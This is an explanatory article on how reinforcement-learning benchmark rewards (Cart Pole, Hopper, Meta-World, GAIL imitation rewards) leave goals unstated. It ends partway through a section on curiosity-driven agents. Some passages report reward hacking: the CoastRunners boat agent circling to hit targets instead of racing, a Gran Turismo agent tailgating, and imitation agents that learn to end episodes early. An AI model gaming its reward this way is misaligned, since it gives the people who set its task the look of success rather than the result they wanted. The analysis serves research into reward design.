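# Benchmark reward functions and the goals they leave unstated

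## What a reward function is and what it takes for granted

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the *agent*, to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, and training changes its behaviour to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. A *reward function* is the rule that produces the number. Researchers compare training methods using benchmarks, which are ready-made environments, such as a simulated robot or a video game, that usually come with a reward function. People who download a benchmark seldom argue about whether its reward describes the right task, because they can guess what the agent is supposed to do by looking at the environment. That works well enough until somebody relies on a reward in a setting where people disagree about the task, or where nobody has looked closely.

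### Cart Pole

The usual first example is Cart Pole. *Basic Usage*, the introduction to the Gymnasium library of training environments, uses it for the reader's first program. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a track. Gymnasium's reference page, *Cart Pole*, defines the *state* (the description of the situation at one moment) as four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two *actions*, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

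Every step earns a reward of +1. Each attempt, called an *episode*, begins with the pole almost upright and the cart near the centre. A *termination condition* ends the episode early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise, the episode ends after 500 steps.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so here it is simply the number of steps, at most 500. Many algorithms count later rewards for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time $t$ onwards as

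$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. The effect on Cart Pole is larger than it sounds. With the same $\gamma$, a full episode of 500 steps is worth about 99 and an episode of 200 steps about 87, so whoever sets the discount factor has also decided that the last 300 steps matter rather little.

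An older version of the task penalizes failure instead of rewarding each step the pole stays up. *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (Anderson, 1987) gives the learner 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on failure, and Gymnasium still offers this as an option. Without discounting, an agent that drops the pole at step 10 and an agent that drops it at step 400 both get −1. The later failure scores better only if the discount factor is below 1. Both rewards give the highest score to a policy that never fails, but they can produce different rankings of policies that fail.

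### What the code leaves out

The +1 does not depend on the cart's position or speed, or on whether the pole stands straight or leans by 11 degrees. An agent that shuttles up and down the track with the pole rocking gets the same 500 as one that hardly moves. Anderson wrote that the problem has no unique solution and that any path avoiding the failure regions is acceptable. He added that one could set the reward to 1 near the vertical *if* one wanted to assume that a vertical pole is desirable.

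The code also contains no reason for wanting the pole up. Keeping this particular pole up has no practical use. Anderson's reason was that balancing it resembles controlling other unstable systems, such as walking on two legs or aiming a rocket thruster. A reader who knows the task as an exercise for learning algorithms won't mind the cart shuttling back and forth, but one who has the rocket in mind probably will.

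Other programmers have written some of these preferences down. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) included a cart-pole among the benchmark tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, next to swimmers, walkers and a one-legged hopper. The code in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.cartpole*, an adaptation of DeepMind's, multiplies four factors:

$$r = \text{upright} \times \text{centred} \times \text{small control} \times \text{small velocity}$$

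The first factor is $(\cos\theta + 1)/2$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and runs from 0 (pole hanging down) to 1 (pole straight up). The factors for a centred cart and a slow pole run from 0.5 to 1, and the factor for gentle control from 0.8 to 1. A lean of 12 degrees therefore reduces the reward by only about one per cent, though in Gymnasium the attempt fails if the pole leans any further. A cart far from the centre can reduce the reward by up to half. Someone who saw only the rewards for nearly upright poles might conclude that the main goal was to keep the cart centred.

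NVIDIA's *Analyzing the Code*, a tutorial for the company's robot-training software, instead adds up five terms: +1 for staying alive, −2 for ending in failure, a penalty equal to the square of the pole's angle in radians, and two small penalties for the speed of the cart and of the pole. In this version, an episode ends only when time runs out or the cart goes out of bounds, not when the pole falls. The angle penalty therefore has to discourage letting the pole tip too far, which ends the episode in Gymnasium.

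All these designers meant "balance the pole", but no two of their rewards rank imperfect policies in the same way. The differences hardly matter in practice, because everyone involved has seen a pole balanced and fills in what the reward leaves out. *Shared understanding* means what the writers and users of a reward agree on without putting it into the code.

### Objective, description, reward and score

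People often speak of "the task" without distinguishing four things that can differ. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that write and revise reward functions automatically, distinguishes the four using the example of a robot arm and a cube.

| Term | Meaning | In the cube task |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | What the designers or users want, written down or not | The arm raises the cube to a target height and keeps it there for two seconds |
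| Task description | The objective as someone puts it in words | "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker." |
| Reference reward | The reward function that comes with the environment | A hand-written formula, for instance a sum of terms for reaching, lifting and holding |
| Benchmark score | The number that ranks trained agents | The share of test episodes with a two-second hold; eight out of ten gives 0.8 |

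The description already leaves out the two seconds. A reach-lift-hold reward also rewards the agent for moving its gripper to the cube, so an arm that hovers there for the whole episode collects reward at every step but gets a benchmark score of zero. Because the benchmark score does not depend on how the arm moves, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* adds a human rating of "naturalness". In its example, an arm that completes the hold but jerks repeatedly gets 2 out of 5.

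In Cart Pole, the last two rows of the table are the same, because the benchmark score is the return under the reference reward. That may be one reason people who learned the subject on Cart Pole conflate the two elsewhere.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, put the designer's problem into a formula:

$$R^{\star} \in \arg\max_{R} \; S(L(E, R),\, I)$$

$I$ is an instruction, in text, video or some other form. $L$ is a learning algorithm that takes an environment $E$ and a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. $S$ scores how well that policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The best reward $R^{\star}$ is the one whose trained policy scores highest. The formula has no symbol for the intended objective, which enters only through what people write into $I$ and $S$. If they leave the two-second hold out of both, the policy trained on $R^{\star}$ can drop the cube after one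 second and still get the highest score.

### Definition or evidence

A reward function can be read as the complete definition of the task. The agent should then, by definition, do whatever earns the highest expected return. This reading rests on the *reward hypothesis*, which Murphy quotes from Richard Sutton. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

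Murphy remarks that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines the term exactly. It treats the designer's goals as a preference relation, which compares any two probability distributions over the finite histories that the designer might observe. The hypothesis is then that a reward function exists for which the designer finds policy 1 at least as good as policy 2 exactly when policy 1 has at least as high an expected sum of (discounted) rewards. Proving that such a reward function exists requires assumptions about the preferences.

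A benchmark's designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, a Cart Pole designer who can hear the wheels scraping may have preferences that no function of the four state numbers captures. Murphy notes that rewards may also have to depend on more than the present moment. The cube's current position does not show whether it has been at the marker for two seconds, so either the state must include a timer or the reward function must have a memory.

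The hypothesis also concerns only whether a suitable reward exists, so it gives no reason to think that the reward in the downloaded file is suitable.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes the other reading, treating the reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The way people talk about Cart Pole seems to favour this reading. If each reward defined its own task, Gymnasium, ManiSkill and NVIDIA would have published three different tasks under one name, and the shuttling cart would be flawless at the first and mediocre at the other two. But people usually describe the three as attempts at the same task. The first reading, that the reward defines the task, still has an advantage on a benchmark, because two laboratories comparing algorithms need one fixed measure, and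 debating what the designer wanted would only get in their way. It becomes a problem when someone uses the reward outside the benchmark and still treats it as the definition of the task.

### Where rewards come from

In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) makes a related distinction between two research problems. The "RL Problem" is how to optimise a given reward without too much data. The "Reward Problem" is where that reward should come from if maximising it is to produce behaviour that people would recognise as intelligent. Mathewson complains that most research assumes a meaningful reward and works only on optimising it.

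His own answer to the second problem is that rewards come from people. In Cart Pole, he says, people designed the physics, decided what was good, better and bad, and coded a signal based on those decisions. The reward in Go also depends on a human choice, although +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move seems to be part of the game itself. Human rule sets differ in rare cases about the result of a finished game, so the developers of the Go program AlphaGo had to choose one. They used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game.

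The two problems are more closely linked than their names suggest. In the formula from *RDA*, the quantity that the designer maximises depends on the learning algorithm $L$, so the best reward for one algorithm may not be the best for another. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* credits this point to Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who argued in 2009 that the best reward for an agent to learn from can differ from the measure by which its designer judges it. A reward function may therefore include some terms only to help the agent learn, which is called *reward shaping*. A reader can't tell those terms from the designer's actual wishes by looking at the reward function's formula alone. NVIDIA's programmers used comments in their code to label the angle term as the primary task and the two speed terms as shaping.

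### Telling a wrong reward from other failures

A trained agent can behave badly because its reward is misspecified or because the algorithm optimises a good reward poorly. *Reward misspecification* is a difference between the reward and the intended objective that changes which behaviour counts as best. Anderson's experiments include an example of poor optimisation. He trained two neural networks on the same pole for 500,000 steps per run, with the same failure signal as the reward. The one-layer network ended up keeping the pole in bounds for about 16 steps per attempt, hardly better than the 12 or so that random pushing achieves. The two-layer network reached about 120,000 with the same reward, so the reward doesn't explain the one-layer network's failure.

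A third possibility is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent does well in training under a correct reward but still learns the wrong goal. If the cube always lies on the left of the table during training, the agent may learn to lift whatever is on the left. In another room, it might then lift a coffee mug, even though the reward function would correctly give no reward for lifting it.

A rough way to tell a misspecified reward from a failure of learning is to compare the return of the behaviour people wanted with the return of the behaviour they got. If the unwanted behaviour has the higher return, the reward is misspecified. If it has the lower return, the learning failed, either because the agent never found the better behaviour or because it learned something in training that does not carry over. The test requires somebody to know what the wanted behaviour is and to produce it or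 at least estimate its return.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known historical case of misspecification, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players. This is misspecification because unwanted behaviour earned more than wanted behaviour. It is also *reward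 hacking*, meaning high reward for behaviour that fails the intended objective.

DeepMind (2020) retells the story as an example of reward shaping, in which the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting blocks along the track. But in OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score, designed for human players, and nobody had added them to help a learning algorithm. The score was good enough for those players, presumably because people who start a boat race already want to finish it.

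OpenAI proposed, among other remedies, training on many games and using them to infer a "common sense" reward, because racing games are typically about finishing. This would teach the agent what human players already assume when they start a game. OpenAI also recognized that an agent trained on games where leaving the road loses a few points might conclude that leaving the road matters little elsewhere.

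## The assumptions written into standard reward functions

Cart Pole's reward has one term, but most benchmark rewards have several, so whoever writes them also decides how to weigh the terms against each other. For example, several groups have written rewards for the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward, and they made quite different decisions.

### Gymnasium's Hopper

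The robot moves in a vertical plane and consists of a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, with three hinges between them. At every step the agent picks a torque between −1 and 1 for each hinge. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reference page from the organisation that maintains Gymnasium, the reward for a step is

$$r = \text{healthy} + v_x - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

Here "healthy" is 1 if the robot is healthy and 0 if not, $v_x$ is the torso's forward speed in metres per second, and $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the three torques. The robot counts as healthy while its torso is more than 0.7 metres up and leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way, and while its other angles and velocities stay between −100 and 100. The first unhealthy step ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after eight seconds, or 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds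 each.

A second contains 125 steps, so a second spent upright earns a reward of 125. Travelling one metre also earns 125, however long it takes. A second upright and a metre of progress are worth the same because both weights are set to 1, and nothing about hopping requires that exchange rate.

The reward function barely penalizes effort. Full torque at all three hinges lowers the reward by 0.003 per step, the same as moving three millimetres per second slower. This does no harm in a simulator, but an engineer with a real motor and a battery would probably want a much larger penalty. The reward for speed has no upper limit, so faster is always better. A robot that drifts backwards at half a metre per second still receives 0.5 per step, which is better than falling over.

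The health limits also contain assumptions. The lean limit rules out a lot of competent hopping. A kangaroo at speed, for example, would fail at once because its trunk is pitched far forward. The limit of 100 on the remaining numbers is presumably there to catch unstable simulations rather than bad hopping. Each episode begins with the robot upright, apart from a tiny random disturbance, and ends when it falls, so the robot never has to stand itself up.

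The reference page describes the goal as making hops that move forward, but the formula doesn't require hopping. A robot that could shuffle along at the same speed would earn the same reward. The omission is visible in the Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper*, a variant that reports several rewards separately instead of adding them up. It has a reward for moving forward, a reward for jumping high and a penalty for the torques. Users can recover the standard Hopper reward by giving these weights of 1, 0 and 0.001.

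Other programmers have chosen other weights. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), the weight on squared torque ranges from 0.0005 to 0.05 depending on the robot. The humanoid also loses reward for moving sideways or up and down, a penalty that would make little sense for a robot meant to hop. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) gives its Hopper a torque weight of 0.1, a hundred times Gymnasium's. It also adds terms for height and for keeping the torso upright, although the stated aim is simply to run forward as fast as possible. Being 10 centimetres below the reference height reduces the reward by 2 per step, which cancels the reward for two metres per second of speed, while being above it adds a small bonus.

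### DeepMind's Hopper

The other widely used Hopper belongs to the DeepMind Control Suite. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) lists three important differences from Gymnasium's version. In the Control Suite version, the torso has an extra link, which adds a fourth joint to control, the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and a fall does not end the episode.

The suite's programmers built most of its rewards from one function, `tolerance`, to keep them between 0 and 1 (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020, *dm_control*). The function returns 1 when a quantity lies inside a chosen interval and 0 when it lies outside. If the programmer also sets a *margin*, the value instead declines smoothly outside the interval, reaching a chosen level when the quantity's distance from the interval equals the margin. Multiplying or averaging these terms gives another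 number between 0 and 1.

For the suite's "hop" task, the paper describes the reward in words, as depending on torso height and forward velocity. In the suite's code it works out as

$$r = [h \geq 0.6] \times \max\bigl(0, \min(v_x/2,\, 1)\bigr)$$

The bracket is 1 if the torso is at least 0.6 above the foot and 0 otherwise. The second factor rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at a speed of 2. ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.hopper*, adapted from DeepMind's code, uses the same two constants. The speed factor has the same shape as the entire reward for the suite's Cheetah, a two-legged running robot. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) gives that reward as $\max(0, \min(v/10, 1))$.

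If a Hopper stands still for 1,000 steps, Gymnasium's formula gives it 1,000, minus at most 3 for the torque it uses to balance. DeepMind's gives it 0, because one of the two factors is 0 at every step. The table adds some other idealised behaviours. Its figures leave out the small torque penalty and the differences between the two bodies, and are for a robot that meets the posture requirements until it falls.

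| Behaviour | Gymnasium return | DeepMind "hop" return |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0 |
| Moves at 2 m/s for 300 steps, falls and stays down | 900 | 300 |
| Moves at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 500 |
| Moves at 2 m/s for 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Moves at 3 m/s for 1,000 steps | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The two reward functions rank the first two rows in opposite order. Under Gymnasium's, a robot that never moves scores higher than one that covers nearly five metres and then falls. Under DeepMind's, the robot that never moves scores no higher than one that lies on the ground throughout. The last two rows differ only under Gymnasium's reward, because DeepMind's gives no extra reward for speeds above 2 metres per second. Gymnasium lists a return of 3,800 as the environment's reward threshold. Reaching it takes an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second, so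 the motionless robot gets more than a quarter of the threshold return.

The DeepMind Control Suite rewards standing in a separate Hopper task called "stand". The only objective is to bring the torso up to a minimum height, and a robot that stays there earns close to the maximum reward at every step. The task is harder than it sounds because the suite starts the Hopper in a random configuration, so the robot usually has to get up first.

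The reward for standing still can also depend on a setting that few readers would notice. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) uses the `tolerance` function in its own Hopper reward, with a minimum height of 0.7, a target speed of at least 2 and a speed margin of 2. A robot standing still is exactly one margin below the target speed, so at each step it earns whatever value the programmer chose for that distance. Over 1,000 steps, it would earn 100 if that value were 0.1 and 500 if it were 0.5.

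The two Hoppers also rest on different ideas of how long the task lasts. Tassa and colleagues treat hopping as a task without an end and use 1,000 steps only as a window for measuring it. Their own agents discount later rewards, with a discount factor of

$$\gamma = e^{-h/\tau}$$

where $h$ is the length of a step in seconds and $\tau$ is the time after which a reward counts for about 37 per cent of its value. For Gymnasium's steps of 0.008 seconds, the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$ makes $\tau$ about 0.8 seconds. Someone who copied the same 0.99 into a simulator with steps of 0.02 seconds would have lengthened it to two seconds, probably without meaning to change the task at all.

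### Scores in games

Game designers write scoring rules for people, so using a game's own score as a reward still involves decisions of this kind, though it seems to involve fewer. AlphaGo's developers, for example, scored Go by the Tromp-Taylor rules. Human players normally stop when both can see which stones are dead, then remove those stones by agreement. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, every stone still on the board counts as alive, so a player who wants a dead stone gone has to capture it. The reward of +1 for a win also ignores the margin, so winning by half a point earns the same reward as winning by fifty.

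For Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, Mathewson recounts that OpenAI's researchers rewarded a weighted sum of signals from the game, not just the final result. Dota experts on the project set the weights by balancing their own opinion of what mattered against experimental results, and changed them only a handful of times afterwards. The team also trained an agent that received a reward only for winning and a penalty for losing. It learned roughly ten times more slowly and stalled for a while in the middle of training, which is good evidence that the extra signals helped. But those signals still reflect the experts' opinions about how to win, and an agent can collect reward for following them in a match that it loses.

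Sony AI's researchers had to revise their reward for the racing game Gran Turismo. The agent earned reward for how fast it advanced around the track, with penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction. Advancing quickly is the same as racing well on an empty track, but against a fast opponent the agent learned to follow the other car and collect large rewards without risking a collision. The researchers then added a reward for passing. They also wanted the agent to respect racing's rules of sportsmanship, which they described as underspecified, so they had to assign numerical values to conduct that the sport leaves to judgement.

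The usual Atari benchmark uses the on-screen score as the reward, but the scale of the scores varies greatly from game to game. When Volodymyr Mnih's team at DeepMind trained one algorithm on 49 Atari games in 2015, it therefore turned every gain into +1 and every loss into −1, which is called *reward clipping*. With clipping, eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man earns the agent no more than eating a dot, though the game awards at least twenty times as many points for the ghost. The team still reported the full game scores, so it evaluated the agents on a different measure from the one it used to train them.

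### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

A published reference reward can change. Gymnasium's Hopper environment gave its health bonus on unhealthy steps too, until the maintainers corrected this in version 5. With the default settings, the error added at most one point per episode. The correction is listed in the documentation page's version history.

A far larger change to the Meta-World benchmark went undocumented. Meta-World has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, opening a drawer or putting an object in a given place. Its developers wrote the first set of rewards, V1, by designing a reward for one task and modifying it for the others. The original task was "pick-place" according to McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, and "pick-place-wall" according to the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*. The pick-place reward leads the arm through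 three stages: reaching towards the object, grasping it and moving it to the goal. For the "reach" task, for example, the developers kept only the reaching stage.

A second set, V2, later replaced V1. In the pick-place task, V1 rewards start slightly below zero and climb to about 1,200 per step on success, whereas V2 rewards run from 0 to 10. The V2 designers also wanted returns to be similar across tasks. This matters when one agent trains on many tasks at once and tries to maximise its average return, because a task with rewards in the hundreds then counts for much more than one with rewards in single figures, even if nobody thinks that task is more important.

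Researchers kept comparing new algorithms with a mix of V1 and V2 results copied from earlier papers. McLean and colleagues retrained three of the algorithms under both sets of rewards. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on a standard set of ten tasks. The "published" column gives the figures that the 2024 paper that introduced the algorithm MOORE printed side by side.

| Algorithm | Published | Retrained with V1 | Retrained with V2 |
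|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published results, MOORE beats Soft Modularization by 17 points. Soft Modularization leads by 10 points when both algorithms train with V1, and by almost 2 when both train with V2. Its published score nearly matches its V1 result, while the published scores for PaCo and MOORE are much closer to their V2 results. On the full set of 50 tasks, MOORE's published 12-point lead becomes a tie under either reward. On the ten tasks, PaCo and MOORE retrained with V2 still score 12 and 5 points below their published results, so implementation differences may explain part of the gap. But most of MOORE's lead seems to have come from comparing algorithms trained with different rewards.

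All of these papers measured performance by success rate, and only the reward used in training had changed. This is easy to overlook if one equates the benchmark score with the reference reward. The effect also depended on the algorithm. The three algorithms in the table learn to predict future return, which McLean and colleagues suggest is harder when reward scales vary widely. MAML, a method for adapting quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with either set of rewards. RL², another such method, did much worse with V1, probably because it receives the raw rewards as part of its input.

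McLean and colleagues made both versions available instead of writing a third. They ask researchers to state which version they used and to rerun older methods instead of copying published results.

### The case for a fixed reward

Meta-World is also a good argument for leaving a benchmark's reward unchanged. Arbitrary weights do not in themselves spoil a benchmark. Voelcker and colleagues distinguish a benchmark from an engineer's simulator. The engineer wants a policy that will control a particular machine, whereas the benchmark's user wants to know whether a *method* of producing policies works well. Few people need a one-legged hopping robot, so it does not matter whether a second spent upright is worth a metre of progress, provided that everybody uses the same weights.

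Tassa and colleagues did not intend users to modify the Control Suite's tasks, because changes would make results harder to compare. Every reward in the suite's benchmark set has the same range, so users can average results over the whole set. A shared reward may also have had more testing than a new one. Tassa and colleagues report that the Atari games in the standard collection went through more than ten person-years of testing, partly to prevent "cheats".

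All this supports the claim that one algorithm earns more of a particular reward than another. The claim that it is better at making robots hop also requires the ranking to hold under another reasonable reward for hopping. Voelcker and colleagues require this of a good benchmark, and found that the ranking did not hold between the two Hoppers.

### Five kinds of assumption

The choices described above fall into five kinds. For each example, the last column names somebody with good reason to choose differently.

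| What the designer has to settle | Example | Who might want something else |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Any win at Go earns +1, whatever the margin | A teacher who wants close games with a beginner |
| Acceptable manner | Gymnasium's Hopper may lean by at most 0.2 radians | A designer copying the gait of a kangaroo |
| When to stop | A fall ends the episode in Gymnasium but not in DeepMind's suite | An engineer whose robot must get up without help |
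| What may be ignored | Full torque costs Gymnasium's Hopper 0.003 per step | The owner of a robot that runs on a battery |
| Time scale | Gymnasium's Hopper has to stay up for eight seconds | Anyone who needs it to keep going all day |

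## How the rules of an environment make up for gaps in the reward

In Gymnasium's Cart Pole, the only code that checks whether the pole is balanced is the rule that ends the episode when it leans too far. Without that rule and the limit on the cart's position, every policy would earn a total reward of 500, including one that lets the pole hang straight down.

An environment's rules contain much of what a benchmark's reward leaves out, though people rarely think of them as part of the reward. The gaps probably go unnoticed mainly because these rules still lead agents trained on an incomplete reward to do roughly what everyone wanted. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from human demonstrations and judgements, a learner can solve Cart Pole by finding out "a single bit", whether the reward is positive or negative. The same goes for MountainCar, in which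 a car has to get up a mountain and the episode ends at the top.

Designers have a good reason for rules that end an episode early. A robot that has fallen and can't get up would otherwise produce hundreds of steps in which its actions make no difference, so ending the episode saves time.

### An imitation learner that has learned nothing

The effect is easy to calculate in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In a popular method called GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a second network, the *discriminator*, takes a state and an action and outputs $D$, an estimate of the probability that they came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward is then higher the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. A common formula is

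$$r = -\log(1 - D)$$

Suppose an untrained discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. Every step then earns $\log 2$, about 0.69, and the agent gets 0 for anything after the episode ends. A Hopper that falls after 50 steps collects about 35, and one that stays up for all 1,000 steps collects 693. This reward contains no information about hopping, but surviving longer always increases the return.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, ran this experiment. With the discriminator fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations, their agent reached a return of around 1,000 on the Hopper, about a third of the expert's. A Gymnasium Hopper also gets 1,000 for standing still for a whole episode, so the agent may have learned little more than to stay on its foot. (The return alone doesn't settle this, since a robot that hops for a while and then falls could get the same number.)

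The agent still did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's action in each state. The comparison is a bit unfair to cloning because Kostrikov and colleagues followed the usual practice of keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which makes imitation harder. They note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full demonstrations.

Papers on imitation often report scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. On the Hopper, an algorithm that ignores the expert can score about a third, so a score of 0.4 would be much less impressive than it looks.

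### When every step has a cost

Some versions of GAIL use $r = \log D$ instead, which is never positive. If $D = 0.5$, the reward is about −0.69 at every step, so a Hopper maximizes its return by falling over as fast as possible, which ends the episode.

The size of the problem depends on something that usually doesn't matter. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the undiscounted return of an episode with $T$ steps from $G$ to

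$$G' = G + cT$$

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. If policies can change the episode length $T$, the ranking can change too. In Gymnasium's Hopper, a robot that stands still for a whole episode scores 1,000, and one that moves at two metres per second and falls after 300 steps scores 900. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers these scores to 0 and 600, so the robot that falls now ranks higher. DeepMind's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the same subtraction would not change the ranking there.

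Rewards that are always positive cause trouble when the agent is supposed to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping agent's, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs 1/2 for it, worth 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the other agent's, so the discriminator outputs 2/3, worth 1.10. The step back never occurs in the demonstration and earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

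$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$$

$$\text{loop: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44$$

Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as base-10 logarithms, 0.3 and 0.477, which doesn't change the comparison. The expert's direct route earns the higher return only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, far lower than it is normally set.

The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block up against another, in as few steps as possible. The agent failed completely with 600 human demonstrations and the always-positive reward.

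*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of diagnostic tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or leave from the second state to a third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should stay for all ten steps. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should leave after two steps, for a return of −2 instead of −10.

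Three published implementations of GAIL were trained 15 times each on both tasks, with demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. Someone comparing two of these implementations on the Hopper could easily mistake a difference in the sign of the reward for a better algorithm.

An algorithm that learns from comparisons between pieces of behaviour did no better. It compared pieces of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks, so the comparisons contained no information. The agent kept whatever reward its network had started with, and its results ranged from random to perfect depending on the run.

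### Learning what an ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed to learn the value of ending an episode instead of leaving it at 0. Their program adds an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator also sees this state in the expert's demonstrations and assigns it a reward $r_a$ like any other. The last step of an episode is then worth

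$$R_T = r_T + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_a$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 99. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, ending an episode becomes valuable, and if the expert never falls, falling becomes unattractive. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

The method works less well when an episode can end in more than one way. In the original program, a robot enters the same absorbing state whether it reaches the goal or walks into lava. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this on five small grid worlds. They also tried a "neutral" reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative and is 0 when $D = 0.5$. The table gives success rates in per cent over 60 test episodes from three training runs. Besides the endings listed, every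 episode has a time limit.

| Task | What ends the episode | Constant reward of −0.69 | Learned value of ending | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | Reaching the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, walk to the goal | Reaching the goal | 25 | 83 | 100 |
| Open the red door out of four | Opening any door | 38 | 26 | 97 |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | Opening the blue door | 0 | 70 | 91 |
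| Cross a room with lava | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65 | 76 | 97 |

Agents given a constant negative reward had seen no demonstrations, but they solved the simplest task every time because finishing it was the only way to stop losing reward. Agents given a constant reward of +0.69 never solved any of the five tasks. When there were four doors, the agent with the negative reward went to the nearest one, which was red about one time in four.

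The neutral reward looks like the best option here, but Jena and colleagues tested it only on tasks that the agent should finish. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined the same formula on tasks where the agent should survive. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's, so the rewards are mostly negative and agents learn to end the episode. Jena and colleagues' results may also somewhat understate how well the learned value of ending works, because they used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm.

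The documentation of the imitation library contains a more basic objection. Learning the value of an ending removes the bias towards long or short episodes, but the rule that ends them still contains information about the goal. All algorithms can now use that information equally well, so comparisons between them are fairer, but they don't show that any of the algorithms could work without it.

### Fixed-length episodes

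The alternative is to run every episode for the same number of steps. An untrained discriminator then gives every policy on the Hopper the same return, 693, so the agent has no incentive to stay upright unless it comes from the demonstrations. Paul Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes in 2017 when they trained agents from human comparisons, so that the agents could not learn the goal from how episodes ended. The imitation library now raises an error if a user trains GAIL or a similar method with variable-length episodes, though the user can turn this check off.

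*seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes "renovated" environments that apply this to well-known benchmarks such as the simulated robots. These environments also remove other sources of information about the reward, such as the game score shown on the agent's screen. Otherwise, an agent that is supposed to learn from people what counts as good play could learn it from the score. The designers of some tasks in the video game Minecraft also considered this problem.

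Fixed-length episodes slow training because the agent spends more time in situations it can't recover from. They also leave the rest of the environment unchanged, and in a video game, the rest can be enough to keep an agent working toward the intended goal.

### Curious agents in video games

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents without any reward from the environment. Each agent had a network that predicted what would happen next, and the agent's reward was the network's prediction error. Such an agent gets more reward in places it has seldom visited or can't yet predict, which is a crude version of curiosity.

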